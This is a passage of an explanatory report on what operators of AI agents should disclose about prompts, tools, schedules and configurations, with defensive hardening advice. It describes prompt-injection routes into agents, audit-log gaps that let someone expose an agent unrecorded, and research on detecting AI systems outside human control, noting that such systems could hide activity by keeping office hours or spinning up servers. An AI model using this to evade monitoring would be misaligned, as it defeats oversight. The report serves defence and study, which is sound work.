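The principle is still good advice for designers. If the shop's payment system rejects refunds over fifty pounds unless a member of staff logs in, the shop could publish the system prompt without weakening the limit. No one has yet built a model that resists persuasion as reliably as that, so secrecy may add some protection where a limit depends on the model. Governments that keep their military ciphers secret may reason the same way, and still design the ciphers to survive a leak.

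### Swire's model of disclosure

Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, but a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tries to work out when each is right by asking how much a disclosure would reveal to attackers that they would otherwise have missed, and how much it would help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
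|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: publishing changes little | Open source: publish |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: weigh one effect against the other |

Hiding works best against a first attack. A camouflaged pit may stop one patrol, but the survivors will tell the next patrol where it is. In Swire's model, the value of hiding something depends on how well it works the first time, how many attacks are possible, how much attackers learn from each one, and how much they tell each other. Many attacks on computers take little effort and are repeated, so secrecy usually protects a firewall or a popular program less well than it protects a military base.

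Shostack (2004) points out in *Swire on Disclosure* that Swire rates these factors only as high or low. Some invented numbers show how they combine. Suppose each email to the bicycle shop has a 5% chance of revealing a rule that an attacker needs, and ten attackers send five emails each. An attacker working alone has about a 23% chance of learning the rule (1 − 0.95⁵). If all ten share what they find, the chance that they all learn it is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

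In practice, the 5% is the hard part. Swire agreed in a reply to Shostack that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. A critic on the Full Disclosure mailing list went further, saying the paper had failed to prove its main idea, that secrecy works when each attack is close to a first attack. The idea is plausible for agents, but nobody has measured these factors across a range of real agents. The ratings below are therefore judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

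| Detail | Does hiding work the first time? | What can repeated attempts reveal? | Who else would benefit from publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt of a public agent | Often not, if the agent is simple | A lot, since anyone can keep asking | Customers and outside reviewers |
| System prompt of an internal agent | Usually | Little, since outsiders may never see a reply | Outside reviewers |
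| Tool list | Partly, since the agent's job gives some tools away | A lot, if the agent chats or its tool server has no login | Developers who want to connect to it |
| Run schedule | Yes, unless the agent posts in public | Each new timestamp helps | Almost nobody |

Hiding a prompt therefore helps a popular product least and a single company's internal agent most, as the internal agent is closer to Swire's military case. Li and colleagues' tests suggest that public agents with long, complex prompts fall in between. The schedule is of so little use to anyone else that even a small security benefit justifies leaving it out of a blog post.

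An attacker may not need the whole prompt. Swire and Shostack discussed whether hackers resemble stock-market investors, who need better information than everyone else to profit. Shostack thought that a hacker needs only enough information to get started and can find out the rest by trying. Swire accepted that, if so, there is less reason to withhold information. For the bicycle shop, concealing nine-tenths of the prompt might protect very little if the remaining tenth names the tools.

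### Outside review and shared fixes

Khan found Cline's flaw by reading its public files, but Cline took weeks to act on the warning. Swire treats the claim that disclosure improves defences as an assumption that can fail, depending partly on the incentives and arrangements for fixing flaws. An operator who publishes a configuration but ignores warnings about it takes on the risk of openness without much of the benefit.

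Openness can also help other operators. According to Swire, disclosure is most useful to defenders when a system has many independent users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them all to make a change. A general can inform only his own troops and order them all to change, but the bicycle shop can do neither because it doesn't know who has copied its configuration. If it publishes a correction to its overly broad Python permission, other retailers can fix their own copies, although an attacker can also read the correction and look for shops that haven't applied it.

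### What agent developers disclose

The bicycle shop is also a customer if it builds its agent on another company's platform. It can't inspect the model or test every safeguard, so it depends on what the developer discloses.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of its 30 products and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Information was missing for 66% of entries for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Developers of 25 products disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 products had no public information about outside testing. Only four products had a system card (a report on testing and risks) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model. Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight categories, while Manus and Moonshot AI's product each had it in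 one.

Developers of the most autonomous products were not much more forthcoming. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* says that developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agents themselves for only four of the 13 with the highest levels of autonomy.

A developer with an empty entry may still have done testing. The Index relied on public material up to 31 December 2025, and only four developers sent substantive comments when its researchers invited corrections. But customers can't see private test results either, so they lack the same information.

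Developers could fill most of these gaps without publishing anyone's configuration. For example, they could report how often prompt injections succeeded in tests and whether the agent runs in a sealed environment. Such reports could point attackers to a weak product, and the Index acknowledges that it could also guide malicious actors towards vulnerable systems. It judges that the benefits outweigh this risk because it uses only public information and reports no new flaws. Some risk remains, since a list of 30 products is easier to use than the hundreds of pages behind it, but the Index doesn't explain how to attack a particular deployment.

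### Published system prompts

A few laboratories publish system prompts for their chat products. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits Anthropic and xAI with doing so and says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not. Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) calls Anthropic the only major laboratory that does. The two sources disagree about xAI, whose record is mixed.

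Simon Willison, a software developer, compares successive versions of Claude's system prompt to see how Anthropic's policies change. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes a long new section that forbids the model to reproduce lyrics. The section appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence. Without the published history, users might have noticed more refusals but would have had to guess whether the instructions or the model had changed.

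The published text is incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that for current models the company publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions used in other chats. Willison notes that the prompts for the company's agents Claude Code and Cowork are missing too. The new prompt also no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, but the model could still describe rules for using it. Its answer to Willison attributed them to separate sections added for each tool. A model's account of its own setup can be wrong, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. Those sections are probably more useful than guidance about lyrics, both to an attacker and to a researcher studying how Claude acts as an agent.

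A published prompt may also differ from the one in use. In May 2025, someone changed the prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok, without authorisation, and Grok began raising the same topic in answers to unrelated questions. CNBC Africa reports that xAI then promised to publish its prompts so that the public could review every change. Two months later, xAI blamed antisemitic replies from Grok partly on a line in its system prompt. Willison found that the line had never appeared in the published history, and suggested that xAI publish new prompts automatically instead of by hand. The published history let outsiders check xAI's explanation, though publication didn't prevent the failure.

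None of these accounts mentions an attack that depended on a published prompt. That is mild evidence that publishing a consumer chatbot's general instructions is safe. It is much weaker evidence about agents with access to private systems, whose prompts these companies mostly do not publish.

### Open traces and AI outside human control

Public traces may help people notice an AI system that is no longer under human control. Bollinger and colleagues studied how outsiders could do this and rated 12 kinds of trace by how feasible each is to detect and how much it would reveal. Four of these traces illustrate the range of ratings.

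| Trace | Feasibility | Value if found |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users share, in which an AI system defies or manipulates them | High | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of a system on new servers | Low without regulators' help | High |
| Public repository activity, including commits and leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

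Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have already used shared conversations to document hundreds of incidents. The last row includes an agent that was active on a code platform for 56 hours without a break. Bollinger and colleagues rate this trace as low in value because future agents could keep office hours and take simulated holidays.

The same records can help both attackers and overseers. For example, certificate logs reveal newly created tool servers to an attacker, but they might also reveal a runaway system setting up servers for itself. But the case for oversight doesn't apply equally to everything operators publish, since none of the 12 traces consists of an agent's instructions or permission settings. An operator who withholds these but leaves commit marks on and reports incidents would do little to hinder this kind of monitoring.

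Monitoring agents through open sources has limits in any case. Bollinger and colleagues describe these sources as "complementary, not primary" and say they can't be used to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. A system trying to hide would also have no reason to keep its commit marks. When the study appeared in June 2026, there was no confirmed loss-of-control incident to test the methods on, so the ratings are based on published literature and 14 interviews.

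The researchers also had to decide how much to disclose. A detailed guide to detecting rogue systems would also show people, and perhaps AI systems, how to avoid detection. But keeping all of it secret would have excluded volunteers, universities and smaller governments from the monitoring. The researchers published the general framework and recommended sharing the more detailed signatures only among restricted groups of practitioners, though they admit that there is "no clean solution". Restricted sharing also requires someone to decide who can be trusted, which may be manageable for a few hundred specialists but not for everyone who runs an agent.

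### When attackers expose their own agents

Attackers also expose details of their own agents by mistake, and defenders read them. In April 2026, The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* described an attacker's server that was open to the internet and held more than 13,000 files. The files included Claude Code transcripts and OpenClaw logs. The attacker used both tools to run and improve a program for breaking into websites.

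The files recorded more than 900 successful break-ins, and the program seemed able to scan millions of targets. The attacker had collected passwords and keys from tens of thousands of settings files, and keys for AI services were the largest category. The transcripts showed the attacker using Claude to understand the program's code, work out why it had missed some targets and plan improvements. Other files showed that the attacker sorted victims by value and concentrated on finance, cryptocurrency and retail. Analysts could learn the attacker's method and priorities from these files, which they could rarely do from a victim's own logs.

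The DFIR Report notified the major victims and brought in law enforcement. It published an account of the operation for other defenders but withheld the server's address because of the sensitive material there. The case shows how much a full working record reveals about whoever runs an agent, and a bank whose agent transcripts leaked would be just as exposed. It is a poor argument for asking honest operators to publish more, since the attacker did not choose to be open and wouldn't follow such a norm.

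### The case for withholding

Publishing is hard to undo, but an operator can always release a private file later. This is a good reason to wait when the benefit to others is small.

Secrecy is particularly useful for monitoring. Shostack notes Swire's view that it greatly helps the defender in surveillance. If the bicycle shop has a person check every fifth refund, a thief who reads about this can stop after four, while one who doesn't know may keep going until the shop notices a pattern. The shop can also keep a thief from learning much from failed attempts by investigating without replying.

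OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, gives further examples of details useful to attackers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. A prompt might name the type of database behind a tool, which would help an attacker choose what kind of malicious query to try. It might also describe an administrator's role, which the attacker could then try to gain.

OWASP says operators shouldn't treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It sees the real fault as storing passwords in the prompt or relying on the model to decide what each user may do. It adds that attackers can almost certainly work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application and watching how it responds.

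An operator can follow both pieces of advice, even though they seem to conflict. To do so, the operator designs the agent as if everyone had read its prompt, but doesn't publish the prompt without a reason. In one of OWASP's examples, a bank's prompt states that customers can transfer up to $5,000 a day, and OWASP warns that an attacker who learns this could exceed the limit. The attacker could do so only if nothing but the model enforces the limit. If the bank's payment system also enforces it, the leak does very little harm.

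OWASP's advice about design is better supported than its claims about how much attackers can learn. Researchers recovered the prompts of most simple applications, but much less of long prompts with many tools. An operator who assumes that the prompt will leak may therefore be too pessimistic, but that does much less harm than relying on the secrecy of a prompt that has already leaked.

Some companies cite security when their real concern is competition. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's later paper, separates the two motives. The bicycle shop might withhold its returns procedure because a rival could copy it without spending anything to develop one. That is a legitimate reason, but it doesn't show that publishing the procedure would help a thief.

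### Disagreements about facts and values

Better evidence could settle part of this dispute. People who favour secrecy tend to assume that configuration details make attacks much more likely to succeed, while people who favour openness assume that attackers can get the details anyway. Experiments support each assumption in some settings. Nobody has counted how often outsiders report flaws in public agent configurations, or how many of those reports lead to a fix before an attack. The value of open traces for catching a runaway system is even less certain.

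Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. If thieves use a company's published configuration to steal customer records, the customers bear much of the harm, while researchers and other operators get most of the benefit of publication. Some people will object to this even if the total benefit exceeds the harm. People also differ on how much everyday theft they would accept for a slightly better chance of noticing a rare catastrophe.

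People may also be owed openness about agents, whether or not it improves security. xAI's stated reason for leaving its prompts unprotected, which Willison quotes, is that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. Similarly, if the bicycle shop's agent refuses a customer a refund, the customer might reasonably want to know the rule, even if publishing it makes fraud a little easier.

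## Which disclosure practices reduce exposure?

An operator that accepts the case for openness can often share the useful part of a detail and withhold the rest, whether in a file, a talk or a blog post. The bicycle shop can tell customers how quickly it replies without revealing the agent's timer, and publish a settings template instead of its own settings.

### What to publish, detail by detail

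| Detail | Who needs it | What an attacker gains | Suggested practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Only the software that uses them | Direct access, often without involving the agent | Withhold, always |
| Permissions | Staff, auditors, people copying the setup | Which actions run without a person's approval | Generalise: say which decisions a person makes |
| Tool list | Developers connecting to a public tool server; customers, in outline | What a hijacked agent could do | Publish for a public tool server; generalise for a private agent |
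| System prompt | Customers subject to its rules; outside reviewers | Rules to get round, and material for a replica | Publish the rules that affect customers; withhold the rest without a reason to share it |
| Integrations | Customers who want to know which companies handle their data | Which outside systems to attack or imitate | Name companies that receive personal data; generalise the rest |
| Schedule | Customers, who need only a response time | When the agent will next read new text | Generalise to a response time |
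| Hosting | Customers with rules about where their data may go | Where to look for the agent and its control panel | Publish the country; withhold addresses |
| Product version | Developers trying to reproduce a fault | Which published flaws may apply | Delay until after the next upgrade |

These rules rest on judgement, since no study has compared operators that follow them with operators that don't. Withholding a detail does little if outsiders can see it elsewhere. For example, leaving a server's version number out of a talk barely helps if the server reports it to anyone who scans it.

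Delaying disclosure reduces exposure for details that lose their value to an attacker over time, such as an old version number or a flaw that the operator has already fixed. It doesn't work for a system prompt that the operator expects to use for years.

Open-source projects like Cline can't easily hide their workflow files, so their maintainers should assume that attackers have read every line.

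### Rewriting a company's post

Suppose the bicycle shop wants to announce its agent, and someone on the team drafts this post:

> Our new support agent has halved your wait for a reply! It runs on HelpLoop 4.1 and checks our inbox every ten minutes, day and night. It can read mail, search our PedalBase customer records and send replies without anyone's approval. It refunds anything up to £50 by itself. Bigger claims go to Dana, who works weekdays from nine to five and also checks every fifth refund. Our full settings are on GitHub if you'd like to copy them.

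A safer version could be longer and tell customers more:

> Our new support agent has halved the wait for a reply. It answers most emails within half an hour, at any time of day. It can look up your order and refund up to £50. Our payment system enforces that limit, and staff decide on anything larger. We also check a sample of the agent's refunds. The company that supplies the AI model, named in our privacy notice, processes your email. If the agent gets something wrong, you can reply with the word "person" and one of us will take over. Retailers who want to build something similar can copy the example settings we wrote for that purpose.

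The revised version omits the product names and version number, which customers don't need and an attacker could use to look up known flaws. It gives a response time instead of the ten-minute timer, and describes what the agent can do for a customer instead of listing its tools. It also omits the boast about approvals.

Dana's name and hours were probably the most useful details for a thief, who could have claimed Dana's approval or made the attempt on a Saturday, outside those hours. The checking rate was nearly as useful, because the thief could have used it to decide when to stop.

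The £50 refund limit stays in the published version, even though it looks sensitive, because honest customers benefit from knowing it and anyone can discover it by asking. However, the shop should publish the limit only if the payment system enforces it, and should also cap the number of refunds per customer so that nobody can collect £49 every week.

The new wording gives a stranger less information, but the inbox is still open, and a reader can still tell that the agent reads mail, looks up orders and pays out money. Zenity's researchers built their replica of McKinsey's agent from little more than that. If the shop had already published the first version, copies might survive in web archives, so the shop would do better to change the checking rate and Dana's role than to edit the post.

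### How strong is the evidence for each protective measure?

Careful wording can't protect an agent whose key has leaked or whose control panel is open. The next table grades the evidence for each measure. The evidence is "strong" if a real attack succeeded because the measure was missing or failed because it was in place. It is "moderate" if it consists of how the software works and leaks or scans that researchers have observed, and "weak" if it consists only of calculation or advice.

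| Measure | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a leaked key, and check that the old one fails | Cline and Aqua both left working keys in place, and attackers used them | Strong |
| Keep agents that read strangers' text apart from release jobs | The route Khan found into Cline's release job ran through shared storage | Strong, from one incident |
| Narrow permissions and preapprovals | Permission limits contained the attack on Datadog's scanner | Strong, from few incidents |
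| Require a login before listing tools | Scanners found GreyNoise's decoy servers within days | Moderate |
| Separate local settings from shared ones | Apiiro traced more than half of the secrets it found to one local settings file | Moderate |
| Scan for secrets before each commit | Researchers' scanners found thousands of secrets after publication | Moderate |
| Pin packages | An unpinned installation can fetch a malicious release | Moderate |
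| Examine the deployment from outside | Researchers keep finding systems whose owners had missed the exposure | Moderate |
| Randomise the schedule | Calculation | Weak |

Even the strong grades come from a handful of incidents and not from controlled trials.

### Keeping secrets out of shared files

Many coding agents read two settings files, a shared one for the team and a local one for each developer. The shared file should contain only the team's agreed rules and variable names. Personal approvals belong in the local file, which git should ignore.

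The developer should put that instruction in the repository, so that every copy includes it, rather than rely on the personal list that Claude Code keeps on one machine. If git already tracks the file, the developer must also tell git to stop tracking it. For packages, listing the files to include is safer than listing the files to exclude, because a new file that nobody thought about is then left out.

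Keeping passwords out of the local file entirely is safer still. If a command reads the password from a variable, the approval that the agent saves will contain only the variable's name. Microsoft similarly advises people who build agents in Copilot Studio to store secrets in Azure Key Vault and have the agent fetch each one when it runs, so that someone who reads the agent's definition doesn't see them.

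A secret scanner can catch many of the remaining mistakes. Before each commit, it searches the change for long random-looking strings and text in the format of a known kind of key, and blocks the commit if it finds any. It can miss a password made of ordinary words or one in a screenshot. Developers can usually skip a check on their own machine, so an organisation should run the scan again on the server that receives the code.

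When a key does leak, deleting the file is not enough. The operator should:

1. create a new key, with fewer permissions if possible, and switch the agent to it
2. cancel the old key
3. try the old key to confirm that it no longer works
4. search the service's logs for anything the old key did since the leak

If the key could be used to do serious damage, canceling it first is safer, even though the agent will stop for a while. Cline would have discovered its mistake at the third step. Aqua instead missed some credentials altogether, which only a complete list of an agent's keys would have prevented.

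The Australian Signals Directorate recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends. Many of the settings files Apiiro found had been public for months, so a credential that lasted an hour would have been useless to almost everyone who came across it.

### Pinning packages and narrowing permissions

Kapner and colleagues advise maintainers to pin each package to a version or a checksum, record the versions of its dependencies, and review updates before accepting them. Someone who had pinned an earlier release of Cline would not have installed the unauthorised one. But a pinned package misses security fixes until somebody updates the pin. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore wants operators to keep a list of approved tools and versions and regularly check that they are still secure.

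Kapner and colleagues say they haven't tested how well their recommendations work. They also want developers of agent products to show users the exact version that will run and the real scope of each permission. Seeing the real scope would have helped the researchers, who misread what permission to use `find` allowed.

The bicycle shop could tighten its configuration as follows, in the same invented notation as before.

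| Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `allow: python *` | `allow: python format_reply` | The agent can run one named program |
| `allow: search_records` | `allow: search_records, sender's orders only` | An email can't make the agent look up another customer |
| `allow: send_mail` | `allow: send_mail, address on the order only` | The agent can't send records to a stranger |
| `mcp: order-search` | `mcp: order-search 1.4.2` | A new release doesn't reach the shop until someone approves it |

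The tools' own code, not just the system prompt, has to enforce the second and third limits. Together, these limits also make forgery less rewarding, because if a thief fakes a customer's address, the agent will write to the real customer.

Microsoft's list of ten common mistakes in Copilot Studio agents includes letting the model choose an email's recipient at runtime. Microsoft recommends that administrators restrict which email actions an agent can use and require a person's approval for high-risk operations. However, people who see many approval requests may agree to them after only a glance, so removing an unnecessary permission is better than adding another approval request.

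In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The attacker could have done much less if the agent had narrower permissions.

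The directorate also recommends giving agents separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. In a project like Cline, an agent that reads bug reports could run on its own machine, with no release keys and no storage shared with the release job. The separation fails if the release job later acts on free text from the agent, since a stranger may have dictated it. If the agent can only choose a label from a fixed list, a successful injection can do little more than mislabel a report.

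### Logins and changed defaults

An MCP server can require a login before listing its tools, but the protocol makes this optional, so developers have to add it.

Servers should apply each user's own permissions, because a login alone doesn't limit what that user can do. Microsoft traces the worst cases it saw to servers that carry out every request with their own permissions instead of the user's. Suppose a warehouse worker at the bicycle shop is allowed to see delivery addresses but not past refunds. If the order-search server has access to everything and doesn't check who is asking, the worker can get the refunds through the agent.

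Many builders keep a product's default settings, so a safer default can protect people who never read security advice. Copilot Studio agents used to be public unless the builder chose otherwise. According to Zenity Labs, Microsoft changed this in a wider set of updates after Zenity's 2024 talk on attacking such agents, and new agents now require users to sign in by default. A builder who selects "No authentication" sees a warning while designing the agent and another when publishing it. Administrators can also block the option for one environment or the whole organisation.

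Zenity Labs does not report how many agents were open before and after the change, so the size of its effect is unclear. A new default also does not undo settings that builders have already chosen. Microsoft describes a help-desk agent whose builder connected it to an internal database and turned authentication off because only colleagues would use it. That agent had more than half of the ten mistakes on Microsoft's list.

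Microsoft is less clear about whose credentials Copilot Studio tools use by default. It says that tools use the credentials of the person talking to the agent, but also that some use the builder's by default. A tool that uses the builder's credentials gives everyone who talks to the agent the builder's level of access, so an administrator should check which credentials each tool uses.

Ending anonymous access to the AADInternals lookup, which gave out details of organisations' Microsoft accounts, probably achieved less. Visitors now have to sign in with a Microsoft work account, which makes automated searches easier to trace and limit. But the tool got its information from Microsoft's own systems, and attackers can still get it there, though less conveniently.

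### Gaps in the logs and checks from outside

Operators might expect an audit log to show when somebody makes an agent public. For part of 2025, Copilot Studio's log did not. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation said it logged but that left no record:

- changing how users sign in to an agent
- changing the settings that record its conversations
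- sharing it with other people in the organisation
- publishing a new version

Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed the login, turned off conversation recording and published the agent. They could then have questioned it anonymously from outside. The operator would have had no record of the changes or the conversation, because Microsoft's separate log of Copilot conversations covers only signed-in users. Datadog does not report that anyone did this.

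Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025. Microsoft rated it "important" and had fixed all four by early October. In November, Datadog found that the first two were again missing from the log in some tests. Microsoft said in December that it was working on another fix, but in March 2026 its engineers said they could not reproduce the fault. Datadog was still seeing the fault when it published its account that month. An operator would most need these two unreliable records to notice the attack described above, although the log should now show when a new version is published.

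An operator can get round such gaps by looking at its systems as a stranger would. Zenity Labs recommends this, and it requires no access to the provider's logs. Using a computer outside the organisation's network and an account with no special rights, a member of staff can:

- read the organisation's public repositories, packages and shared conversations
- try to open each control panel without a password
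- connect to each tool server and see whether it lists its tools before asking for a login
- ask each public agent what it can do, and compare the answer with its actual permissions

The bicycle shop could do all of this in an afternoon. It should test only its own systems, get permission where a supplier's rules require it, and repeat the exercise after upgrades, which may change settings.

Microsoft says that more than half of the attacks it sees on software in the cloud, including AI applications, exploit misconfigurations. A check from outside can find many of these misconfigurations, but it will miss an agent that nobody has listed. Staff therefore also need to search employees' personal accounts, where Glow found most of the leaked screenshots.

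### Do random schedules help?

An operator can make an agent's next run harder to predict by varying the interval between runs. Suppose an agent on a public forum runs every four hours, and a moderator deletes an attacker's posts after ten minutes. If the attacker knows the schedule, one post just before a run is enough to reach the agent.

If the agent picks each interval at random, with every length between two and six hours equally likely, the average is still four hours. The standard deviation is the width of the range divided by √12, or 4/√12 ≈ 1.15 hours, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is 1.15/4 ≈ 0.29. Li took values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy, and this is well below that, so the agent would still look automatic.

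But the agent's next run is much harder to target. It could now start at any time in a 240-minute period, so a post that stays up for only the first ten minutes has about a 4% chance (10/240) of being there when the agent runs. The attacker could put up one post after another, but might need as many as 24, which a moderator would probably notice.

An attacker who can see when the agent runs can improve the odds by waiting for an interval that lasts longer than five hours, as one in four does. After five hours, the agent must wake within the next 60 minutes, and a single post has a 17% chance of success.

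The operator can prevent this by giving the agent a 1 in 240 chance of running each minute. Runs are still four hours apart on average, but the attacker can no longer use the time since the last run to predict the next one.

| Schedule | CoV | Chance that one ten-minute post catches the next run | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4 hours | 0 | Almost certain | Predictable |
| Any interval from 2 to 6 hours | 0.29 | 4% at first, 17% after five hours | Still looks automatic |
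| A 1 in 240 chance each minute | About 1 | 4% at any time | One interval in 20 is longer than 12 hours |

These figures assume that the attacker knows the rule, so the operator loses nothing if the rule becomes public. The third schedule also has a CoV too high for Li's method to label the agent autonomous, but activity throughout the night could still reveal that it is.

Random schedules aren't worthwhile for the bicycle shop, because a malicious email stays in the inbox until the agent reads it, and customers would get slower replies. They make sense only where hostile text disappears quickly and an occasional long delay is acceptable.

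### What official guidance covers

Government guidance from 2026 covers most of these protective measures but few of the choices about disclosure. The Australian Signals Directorate's document, which the American agency CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped write, is the most detailed for ordinary operators, but it gives no advice on whether to publish an agent's prompt, configuration or schedule. It comes closest when it warns that attackers who listen in on messages between agents could learn how a system works. It does encourage organisations to share threat intelligence and evaluation results.

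Newer US documents use the term "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to do so. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Several would also help the bicycle shop, such as limiting an agent's network access to an approved list and expecting agents to find and exploit misconfigurations.

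The tenth practice, "Share Information Publicly", applies to reporting incidents, not to everyday decisions about what to publish. The document is also about agents that misbehave without instructions from anyone, and it classifies an action that follows a prompt injection as instructed. An attack like the one on Cline would therefore not qualify as the kind of incident it covers.

NIST, the American standards institute, is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists single agents and teams of agents only as proposed use cases, so operators have no finished set of controls to follow. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a separate NIST series on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic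 AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December on CISA's most recent advice, which responds to the spread of attacks that use AI.

OWASP tells operators not to rely on keeping a system prompt secret, and MITRE tells them to limit what they reveal about agents' tools and workflows. NIST may eventually offer advice on disclosure too. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI, with a focus on agents. The draft also classifies how much an attacker knows, so advice on what operators should publish would fit there. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.
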